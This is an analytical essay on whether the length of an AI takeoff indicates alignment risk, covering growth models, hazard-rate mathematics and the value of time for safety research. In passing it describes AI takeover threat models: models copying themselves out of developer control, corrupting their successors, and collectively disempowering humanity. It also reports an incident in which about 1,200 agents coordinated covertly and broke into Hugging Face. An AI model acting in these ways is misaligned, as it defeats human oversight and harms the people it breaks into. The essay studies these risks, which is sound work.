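# Takeoff duration as a proxy for alignment risk

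## What takeoff duration measures and how it is read as a sign of risk

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Misalignment in a weak system is mostly a nuisance, since people can retrain the system or switch it off. Researchers worry about systems capable enough to prevent that. Alignment risk is the probability that misaligned AI causes an irreversible loss of human control.

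Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of cognitive work to surpassing humans at nearly all of it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting such a period. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes humans at intellectual work could design a better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the process as a chain in which each AI system creates the next.

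Takeoff duration is the calendar time between two capability milestones, and a figure for it means little unless the milestones are specified. Unless a forecaster says otherwise, the figure is for a full-speed takeoff, in which developers advance as fast as they can, with no deliberate slowdown.

Estimates of takeoff duration come from growth models, which relate computing power, research labour and investment to the pace of AI progress. These models do not represent whether the resulting systems do what their developers want. Readers commonly treat a short takeoff as dangerous and a long one as comparatively safe, but concluding that a one-year takeoff will probably go badly requires assumptions that the models do not include.

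### How a growth model produces a duration

The best-known model of takeoff duration is Tom Davidson's, published as a draft in 2023 when he was at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His *Takeoff speeds report* mostly measures the time between the point when AI could readily take over 20% of all cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily take over 100%. Davidson weights each task by the pay people received for doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find the change profitable and could finish the engineering within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace every human worker at those tasks. The measure therefore concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone is using it that way.

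To turn this into years, Davidson places the two milestones on a scale of effective compute. Compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI system. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer calculations, so Davidson multiplies compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer whose algorithms become ten times as efficient has ten times the effective compute on the same chips. Differences on this scale are large, so forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000, and half an order is roughly a factor of three.

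The duration is then the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between 20% and 100% automation (the distance) divided by the number that developers add per year (the speed). *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, gives the reasoning behind both numbers.

One argument for a small distance, of one or two orders of magnitude, is that brain size has a large effect on intelligence in humans and other animals. Another is that automating only a fifth of a job is difficult in practice. The argument for a distance of four to eight orders is that tasks in the economy vary, and some suit AI far better than others. The median on the slides is three to four orders.

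The estimate of speed starts from the decade before 2023, when effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year. More spending contributed about 0.5, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper chips 0.1. In the slides, the contribution from spending falls to 0.3 during takeoff, as developers run into limits on budgets and the world's supply of chips, while AI speeds up research and so doubles the contributions of algorithms and chips to 0.8 and 0.2. The total is 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. The doubling is the only part of the division that accounts for AI improving AI.

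| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders per year) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 years, rounded to 3 |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The longest duration is 32 times the shortest, because an eightfold disagreement about the gap multiplies a fourfold disagreement about the speed.

The median case fits Davidson's estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. His best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, which takes 3.1 years at 1.3 orders a year. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Those rates would close the gap in just under six years and in two years, respectively. The 16-year case fits less well. It requires growth of only about threefold a year, and Davidson finds it hard to get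 more than ten years out of the model unless full automation takes at least 100 times as much training as his median estimate. As long as progress is continuous, he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 40% chance that it lasts more than five.

The full model is much more complex than a division. In a 2023 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, and a simulation draws a value for each from a range. One parameter sets how much the tasks that AI cannot do slow down everything else. Alexander also notes how much guesswork goes into estimating the gap, for which Davidson uses a distribution running from one to nine orders of magnitude.

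Davidson's main measure stops at full automation. After that, progress accelerates if AI researchers improve their successors faster than improvements become harder to find. In a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson explained this condition with a toy example. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the findings double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The next doubling takes four papers, but two researchers now share the work and finish in two months, so progress accelerates. If the next doubling took eight papers instead, the two researchers would need four months, and progress would slow.

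Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the same condition into an equation. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Writing A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, they assume

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

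where λ describes how much extra labour adds to progress and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E equals kA for some constant k. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, or, as the authors usually put it, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

They use averages of earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

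The 17-month estimate is uncertain. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, and the paper notes that growth in compute may have inflated the historical estimates of r. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down rather than accelerate. Even if the estimate is correct, it would apply equally to automated researchers that faithfully serve their developers and to misaligned ones that still do the research.

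### Durations with different endpoints

These 17 months and Davidson's three years are estimates of different intervals. Davidson measures from when AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, while Chan and colleagues measure from when AI does all of AI research. Even a single author gets very different figures by changing the milestones, as the first three rows below show.

| From | To | Duration | Forecaster |
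|---|---|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | about 3 years | Davidson |
| Firms use AI in 20% of economic tasks | Firms use AI in more than 95% | about 10 years, if AI is aligned | Davidson |
| AI matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI very significantly surpasses humans at them | less than 1 year | Davidson |
| AI does all AI research and development | Software progress is ten times as fast | about 1.5 years | Chan and colleagues |

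Davidson calls the interval in the first row "capabilities takeoff" and the one in the second "impact takeoff". The same forecast may therefore be reported as ten years or three years, depending on which interval is meant. He also reports that takeoff is slower when he measures its start and end by AI research tasks instead of tasks across the whole economy. AI will probably automate AI research early, so by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, it will already be doing more than 20% of the research. The economy-wide measure therefore starts later.

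The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff using milestones inside the AI companies. One milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, which fully automates software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) counts this milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The interval ends at superintelligence or, in the group's more recent forecasts, at top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A duration between those points leaves out the years in which AI automates part of coding and part of office work, which Davidson's measure may include.

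Calculating such a duration requires an assumption about what happens after coding is automated. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research organisation METR, presents a model that gives only arrival dates. The paper explains that the AI Futures Model has a second phase, in which AI with superhuman research taste, meaning judgement about which research to pursue, accelerates progress further. METR's model has no such phase because it treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. METR also starts takeoff later, at a superhuman AI researcher rather than at the Automated Coder.

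Takeoff duration is the difference between two dates, so moving either date changes it. In the discussion under the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster expects the Automated Coder earlier than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project does, and top-expert-dominating AI later. This forecaster therefore predicts a longer takeoff, but part of the extra length comes from expecting powerful AI sooner, which does not seem reassuring.

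Other forecasters measure takeoff by economic output. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra includes in this group the GATE model from the research institute Epoch AI and the definition used by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Cotra also includes Davidson's report, though he treats output growth as a secondary measure. He distrusts it because, in his model, unlimited cognitive labour with fixed technology and physical capital raises output only about fourfold. Output can therefore stay modest long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities, so a duration based on output is a poor measure of how fast those capabilities came.

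Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, AI would deliver per calendar year. In the fast takeoff she describes, batteries, materials and spacecraft barely improve while AI improves its own software, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or less. The systems' cognitive abilities in the same scenario would rise smoothly over several years. She adds that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two often mean a rather mild version. This makes their takeoff from AGI to superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

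Forecasts of arrival dates show how large an effect the wording of a milestone can have. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later.

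### From duration to danger

People associated speed with danger before the models existed. Alexander describes two schools in the debate. People around Open Philanthropy expected AI to rise gradually, among many actors, and with a fair chance of survival. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, expected a single, sudden catastrophe. Anyone who came to the subject through that dispute learned to associate a slow takeoff with a survivable one.

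The framework's slides list several consequences of a faster takeoff. Researchers would have less time to study AI systems similar to those that will pose an existential risk. There would be fewer warning shots, which are incidents that show people what AI can do or how it can go wrong before the damage is irreversible. Fewer displays of capability would draw in fewer companies and governments, and fewer displays of risk would lead to less consensus and worse coordination. AI would also have less chance to transform the world before it becomes dangerous. The list also includes power imbalances, which would emerge more easily, but these can arise even with perfectly aligned AI and so are a different risk from misalignment.

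Davidson is more cautious in his report. He writes that takeoff speed is "correlated with a few factors that are strategically important", and he qualifies the claims about warnings and research time with "all things equal". People tend to drop both qualifications when they use the shorthand that fast takeoff is bad.

Alexander argues that companies need clear criteria for halting and reassessing safety because "progress will get faster just when it becomes most dangerous". Davidson raised a similar concern in his Anthropic talk, that the acceleration might arrive just as new dangerous capabilities emerge and existing alignment techniques stop working. Both are concerned that speed and danger may coincide within the takeoff, but its total length in years does not show whether they do.

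Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. They write that it would leave "less time to steer away from these risks" and less time to coordinate on slowing or forgoing particular capabilities. Society would also have less time to adapt, especially where defence depends on physical work that AI cannot speed up. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and administer them one recipient at a time. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so its agreement with his list is weaker confirmation than an independent paper's would be.

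The paper also describes a way of losing control that does not depend on how long takeoff lasts. It argues that as people take less part in AI research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and misaligned systems could corrupt the development of their successors. This danger comes from handing over the research, so a ten-year takeoff in which humans drop out in the second year would have it in full, perhaps to a greater degree than a two-year takeoff in which they stay involved. The paper concedes that AI could speed up safety research as well. Ord's concern is that capabilities may speed up more than safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. If everything sped up equally, a short takeoff would contain as much safety research as a long one.

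Written out, the usual inference from duration to alignment risk has four premises.

1. A shorter takeoff gives people less time with AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do irreversible harm.
2. With less time, people see fewer warnings of misalignment.
3. With fewer warnings, developers correct fewer faults before dangerous systems exist.
4. With fewer corrections, an irreversible loss of control is more likely.

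These premises imply that a shorter takeoff carries more alignment risk. Growth models support only premise 1, the claim about time, and only in part, because they estimate the months between two levels of capability but not where between them danger begins. That requires a separate judgement. Davidson judges that AI will be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Two takeoffs of equal length can differ in how many months come before and after the point where danger begins.

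Changing the length of takeoff in Davidson's model also changes when it starts and ends. If Davidson holds the difficulty of full automation fixed and shortens takeoff by two years, full automation arrives three years later, because weaker systems have done less to speed up the research. AI that could automate 20% of tasks arrives five years later. The faster takeoff leaves people less time with advanced systems but more years to prepare before takeoff begins, and duration alone is not enough to determine how to weigh these two effects.

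The claim that a shorter takeoff brings fewer warnings depends on how often warnings appear, which growth models don't include, and months may be a poor unit for measuring that rate. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, given cyber evaluations to complete in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also estimate that one developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level. A few months with that many agents at work might offer more chances to observe misbehaviour than several years with a few thousand, provided that someone is watching and the misbehaviour is visible.

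The remaining premises concern what developers do with a warning and how much a correction lowers the risk, and effective compute has no bearing on either. The framework's slides list different limitations: the model ignores data, assumes no delay between developing AI and deploying it, assumes that capabilities improve continuously, and equates capability with compute times algorithms. These all concern how well the model tracks capability, and the list does not include misalignment.

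In his written account of the model, Davidson says that how quickly AI changes the world depends on whether it is aligned. If AI is aligned, he weakly expects its economic impact to grow more slowly than its capabilities, because people decide where to deploy it. If it is misaligned, the impact could come very suddenly, when AI systems collectively recognise that they can disempower humanity and try to do so. Here misalignment shortens the takeoff, whereas the usual inference is that a short takeoff creates the danger.

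## Danger that grows with time and danger that comes with each advance

An extra month of takeoff is usually counted as a benefit because developers can use it to find and correct faults, but people also spend that month living alongside AI systems that may already be misaligned. If nobody learns anything in the extra time, a long takeoff could be either safer or more dangerous than a short one, depending on whether danger accumulates with each month or with each advance in capability.

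### Adding up hazard

Models of catastrophe usually use a hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe strikes in a given month if it hasn't already struck. At a hazard rate of 0.01, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% over one month and about 89% (0.99¹²) over twelve.

When the hazard rate changes from month to month, adding the monthly rates is easier than multiplying the monthly survival probabilities. The sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Twelve months at a hazard rate of 0.01 per month give a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%, as before.

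Cumulative hazard (H) can rise without limit, while the probability of catastrophe approaches 100% without reaching it. Raising H from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the probability from 9.5% to 18.1%. Raising it from 2.0 to 2.1 increases the probability from 86.5% to 87.8%, because most of the added danger falls in histories where the catastrophe has already happened. A policy's effect in percentage points therefore depends heavily on how much danger there was to begin with.

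### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and grows for as long as the condition lasts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example. A step risk comes from a single risky event and occurs during or just after it. The paper classes the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk would probably stop rising after that, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the superintelligence could prevent any others.

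The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to misalignment. Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and both kinds of danger contribute to it. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. State hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in operation. Step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If safety research has achieved nothing so far, the hazard rate is

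hazard rate = h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt

where dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises.

To find the cumulative hazard, Gan adds this up over capability levels instead of months. During a short time dt, capability rises by a small amount dF. The step hazard for that time is k(F) · (dF/dt) · dt, which is simply k(F) · dF, because the time cancels. The state hazard is h(F) · dt, and it does not cancel. It equals h(F) · (dt/dF) · dF, where dt/dF is the time spent per unit of capability. Adding both from F = 0 to F = 1 gives

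H = ∫ h(F) · (dt/dF) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Slowing down increases the total state hazard, because developers spend longer at each level, but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. At half the speed, developers face half the step hazard per month for twice as many months.

Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month at every capability level and step hazard adds up to 0.5 over the whole takeoff. An 18-month takeoff then has a cumulative hazard of 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68, which gives a 49.3% chance of catastrophe. A 36-month takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, which gives a 57.7% chance. The longer takeoff is more dangerous, contrary to the usual inference.

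Suppose total step hazard falls in proportion to speed, so going half as fast cuts it from 0.5 to 0.25. The 36-month takeoff then has a cumulative hazard of 0.61 and a 45.7% chance of catastrophe, both lower than for the 18-month takeoff. The only change is the assumption that the same advance is safer when developers make it more slowly. Without this assumption or any benefit from safety research, speed itself does not add danger.

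| Takeoff duration | Chance of catastrophe if total step hazard is always 0.5 | Chance of catastrophe if step hazard is proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 44.6% | 66.4% |
| 18 months | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| 30 months | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| 36 months | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| 60 months | 66.7% | 52.8% |

Even when speed is dangerous, a slower takeoff reduces risk only up to a point. In this example, the risk is lowest at 30 months. A takeoff of more than 50 months is riskier than one of 18 months because the added state hazard outweighs the risk avoided by going slower.

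Step hazard could depend on speed for mundane reasons. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months, whatever the pace of progress. An 18-month takeoff then has three large leaps in capability, and a 36-month takeoff has six leaps half the size. If the danger of a leap grows with the square of its size, each small leap is a quarter as dangerous as a large one, and the six together are half as dangerous as the three. If the danger is proportional to the size, the six small leaps have the same total danger as the three large ones, as in Gan's equation.

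### Slowing down when safety research achieves nothing

In Gan's full model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard. Gan's Proposition 7 covers the extreme case in which it lowers neither. Suppose a developer must limit capability research to a constant share of its computing power, smaller than the share it would choose at full speed. The developer then takes longer to cross every capability level. Total step hazard stays the same but state hazard rises, so the cumulative hazard is higher than at full speed. The result requires only that state hazard is above zero over some range of capability. It also holds if safety research has a small enough effect.

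Gan quantifies this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and Gan assumes half is state hazard and half is step hazard.

One of the group's proposals for slowing AI would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, capability research gets 7.7% of computing power instead of 50%, and takeoff lasts 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, to 80.4%. Another proposal would make developers use older models for their AI research. With models 21 months old, the chance of catastrophe rises by 16.8 points, to 91.8%. Proposition 7 does not cover this rule, but the increase has the same cause.

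The limit on computing power increases total state hazard by about a third, while the lag increases it to more than two and a half times its full-speed value. Both rules delay capability milestones by at most about a year, so the delay alone does not explain the difference. The lag adds months late in takeoff, when the models in operation are most dangerous.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, while Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Starting from 10%, divided the same way between state and step hazard, the limit on computing power would add less than 2 percentage points and the lag about 7. The assumption that safety research is useless is also the least favourable one for a rule that moves computing power into it. If the research works reasonably well, the same rule lowers the risk.

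Gan also stops counting hazard when takeoff ends, on the grounds that top-expert-dominating AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. Without this assumption, finishing sooner is much less attractive. Suppose the state hazard of 0.01 a month in the example above continued after takeoff. Over the five years after the Automated Coder, it would add 0.6 to the cumulative hazard whether takeoff lasted 18 months or 36, and the two would be equally dangerous. If the models at the end of takeoff were more dangerous per month than the earlier ones, the slower takeoff would be safer over those five years.

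*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models this kind of lasting danger as "mounting extinction risk". In one version, the hazard rate rises towards a ceiling as consumption grows and never falls. Unless someone acts to reduce the risk, faster growth brings the high hazard sooner without also bringing a safe period sooner, because no safe period follows.

### When acceleration lowers total risk

The best-developed case for speed therefore depends on what comes after the dangerous period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this case for technology in general. It starts with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative hazard is then the hazard rate at each level times the time spent there. This is Gan's state hazard extended into the indefinite future.

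If the hazard rate never falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. If it does fall fast enough, acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels. Stopping permanently at any level where the hazard rate is above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually.

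In Gan's scenario, the model at the start of takeoff has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. If developers stopped there and learned nothing more about safety, it would take about 49 years to accumulate as much hazard as the 18-month takeoff. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes a related objection, that the case for speeding through danger probably fails if the peak risk ahead is high enough. The commenter is thinking of artificial general intelligence, and would rather raise the share of resources that goes to safety than change the rate of growth.

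Trammell and Aschenbrenner state two limits on their result. Acceleration reduces risk only if the world is already on course to become ever safer, and the result applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They illustrate the second limit with a hazard rate equal to A · x. The technology A becomes more dangerous as it advances, while x falls as protective tools and policies improve with calendar time, regardless of A. If x falls as 1/(1 + t)² and A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If A instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An AI takeoff could easily resemble this example, since AI can speed up capability research without speeding up lawmaking or the training of inspectors by the same factor.

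They expect the world to become safer because, as people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more. A planner who weighs the two gives up more and more consumption for safety, so the hazard rate first rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In the model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of additional consumption declines quickly enough with wealth.

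In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An 18-month takeoff would end long before the peak, so this mechanism could help only if AI made people richer almost as abruptly and they spent the gains on safety immediately. The planner is also idealised, and competing AI companies have weaker reasons for caution than a planner who bears all the losses. They accept that acceleration can increase risk given "sufficiently extreme policy failures". Their total risk also includes every man-made catastrophe, so a faster takeoff might reduce the years of exposure to nuclear war and still carry more alignment risk.

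Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse step risk separately and call it transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, however many other experiments are under way, then running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, as in Gan's equation. Stopping altogether would avoid the risk from later experiments.

In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader commenting on an earlier draft was puzzled that faster growth did not raise the peak of the hazard curve. Step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance, would peak higher under faster growth. But a higher peak does not by itself mean more total danger, because at twice the speed the monthly step hazard doubles and lasts half as long.

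Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other cases by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ. For a given policy and level of technology, the hazard per unit of progress is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1).

- If ζ is 1, speed cancels and transition risk is the same at any pace.
- If ζ is above 1, the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed, and the same advance is more dangerous when it happens quickly. The last column of the table above corresponds to a ζ of 2.
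- If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces even transition risk.

When ζ is above 1, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that total risk may then be lowest at some finite rate of growth. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, reproduces the passage. That rate, which corresponds to the 30-month takeoff in the example, is above zero as long as there is any state risk. In their abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the risk-minimising rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

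This does not establish whether an AI takeoff would be faster or slower than the rate that minimises risk. 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, but that slowing down somewhat makes it less likely if progress is already faster than the risk-minimising rate. In the example, developers heading for an 18-month takeoff are already moving faster than that rate.

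### Which type misalignment resembles

Some misalignment dangers clearly grow with time. Gan's example is a deployed model that acts against its developers' intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. If a model would copy itself out of its developer's control when someone left a server unsecured, the danger grows with time because people make more such mistakes over a longer period.

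Other dangers come with a particular advance. Suppose the first model capable of taking control has the wrong goals and acts on them as soon as its training ends. The risk is the same whether developers train that model in 2028 or 2030, if they learn nothing about safety in between.

A model that is misaligned from the start but has to wait for an opportunity is harder to classify. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model takes control at a hazard rate of 0.2 a month. The chance of catastrophe is 9.1% after one year and 9.9% after two, and it can never exceed 10%. The overall hazard rate starts at 0.02 a month, and treating that as a constant state hazard would give a 21% chance after one year and 38% after two. Those estimates are far too high because the months are not independent. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the model is probably aligned.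 Nearly all the risk came from training the model, even though the catastrophe might happen many months later.

If a misaligned model takes control at a hazard rate of only 0.005 a month, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6% after one year and 1.1% after two. It nearly doubles when the time doubles, as expected for a state hazard. People who agree about how likely a model is to be misaligned can therefore disagree about whether a longer takeoff adds danger, depending on how quickly they expect a misaligned model to find an opportunity to take control.

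Another dispute is over whether quick advances are more dangerous than slow ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), attributes step hazard to "destabilizing transitions during rapid capability jumps". The phrase suggests that a rapid jump is worse than a gradual one, but the equation makes step hazard proportional to speed, so an advance carries the same total step hazard whether it is fast or slow. Both papers assume this proportionality, and Gan lists it among the limits of the analysis in the main paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the consequences of different values of ζ but likewise do not estimate which value applies to AI.

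Months may also be the wrong unit for state hazard. Gan's state hazard depends on how capable a model is, not on how many copies are running. In the scenario, developers' computing power doubles every six months no matter how slowly capability advances, so it grows 8-fold during an 18-month takeoff and 64-fold during a 36-month one. A developer that reaches a given capability later can therefore run many more copies of the model. If each copy adds to the chance of catastrophe, slowing down could add more state hazard than the extra months alone would. Limiting the number of copies in use would then reduce state hazard without delaying any capability milestone.

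## How time is turned into safety knowledge

An extra month of takeoff makes later models safer only if people learn something useful in that time. How much they learn depends on how many researchers work on safety and how much computing power those researchers have. The findings help only if they still apply to stronger models. Two takeoffs of equal length can therefore leave developers with very different amounts of protection.

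### Safety knowledge in the hazard model

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, of methods for aligning models, testing them and seeing inside them. S is zero at the Automated Coder, and research adds to it from then on. The stock scales down state hazard and step hazard alike, so the hazard rate becomes

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · exp(−S)

An S of 0.69 halves the hazard rate, and an S of 1.39 cuts it to a quarter. Gan defines S by the protection it provides, so papers that make no model safer do not increase it.

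Early findings protect every later model, so the value of a month of research depends on how much danger lies ahead. Suppose a month removes 8.3% of all later hazard, the figure Gan uses. If the chance of catastrophe in a takeoff is 75%, an extra month at the start lowers it to about 72%. If the chance is 10%, the same month lowers it to about 9.2%.

Safety productivity determines how fast S grows. In Gan's scenario, developers normally spend 5% of their computing power on safety research. Half of the growth in S comes from studying models already in use, which needs no separate computing power. The other half rises with the square root of safety research's share of computing power. Moving all computing power into safety research would raise that share 20-fold, but S would grow only 2.7 times as fast.

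### Where the 8.3% comes from

The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project describes a scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, independent risk assessors judge that a safety-case regime could reduce the risk to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Under the regime, assessors with employee-level access to each company estimate the risk it is taking, and the government sets a limit on that risk.

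The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. It does not estimate how much a month of research achieves. To estimate this, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power stops growing. Capability then follows the same path as in a full-speed takeoff, but a year later. The remaining unknown is how productive safety research must be for the risk to be 40%.

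1. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511.
2. If S grows by 0.0861 a month, each month removes 8.3% of later hazard, since exp(−0.0861) is 0.917. Twelve months multiply later hazard by 0.356, which reduces 1.386 to 0.493.
3. Developers still have a model in operation during the pause. Its hazard rate starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as S grows, which adds 0.018.
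4. The total is 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose 0.0861 because it gives 40% for the last step. The 8.3% therefore restates the AI Futures Project's judgements in other units, and nobody has measured it. Gan writes that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates", and in the companion paper calls the link between the 40% and this pause "a modeling assumption".

Small changes to the judgements change the result considerably. If the assessors had expected the regime to reduce the risk only to 60%, the same calculation would give 3.6% a month, and if they had expected it to reduce the risk to 20%, it would give 14.5%. If the regime corresponds to a six-month pause instead of a year, the original 40% implies 15.6% a month.

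The AI Futures Project also expects the regime to push companies towards safer but more expensive designs, closer monitoring of models in use and the withdrawal of any model they catch misbehaving, which a pause would not do. If these measures account for part of the fall from 75% to 40%, a month of research is worth less than 8.3%.

Other people's judgements imply very different values. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. If the difference is spread evenly over 120 months, each month cuts later hazard by about 2.4%, ignoring the danger of waiting. But the two plans also differ in political will and in how carefully developers proceed, so this figure, like Gan's, includes the effects of more than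 time.

A commenter under Nate Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* gives time much less weight. They guess that each doubling of the interval between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. If that interval were 18 months, an extra year would be worth less than 1%. Another commenter replies that the interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it.

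The direction of the effect in Gan's scenario is less fragile than its size. A short pause at the start lowers total risk if research removes more hazard than waiting adds. The hazard ahead is 1.386 and waiting adds 0.00235 a month, so research needs to remove only about 0.17% of the later hazard each month. This low threshold depends on the assumption that the model is fairly safe at the start of takeoff.

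Even under Gan's assumptions, a month is worth 8.3% only if developers use it in one particular way. The table applies the same productivity to three versions of the 12-month pause. After each pause, capability follows the full-speed path and safety research returns to its usual share.

| What developers do during the pause | Growth of safety knowledge | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Usual rate throughout takeoff | 75% |
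| Use all computing power to serve customers | Half the usual rate | 57% |
| Keep safety research at its usual share | Usual rate | 40% |
| Move capability research's computing power into safety research | 2.2 times the usual rate | 15% |

The three pauses each lengthen takeoff by 12 months, but the resulting risk ranges from 15% to 57%. Someone who knew only that takeoff lasted 30 months could not tell which risk people had faced.

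### Calendar time and research labour

The amount of alignment research done in a year can vary widely. If 300 people work on alignment throughout a six-year takeoff, they supply 1,800 researcher-years. If takeoff instead lasts 18 months, but AI systems do as much alignment research as 3,000 additional people, together they do the work of 3,300 people. That amounts to 4,950 researcher-years, almost three times as much work in a quarter of the time. Nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so we can't say whether either amount is enough.

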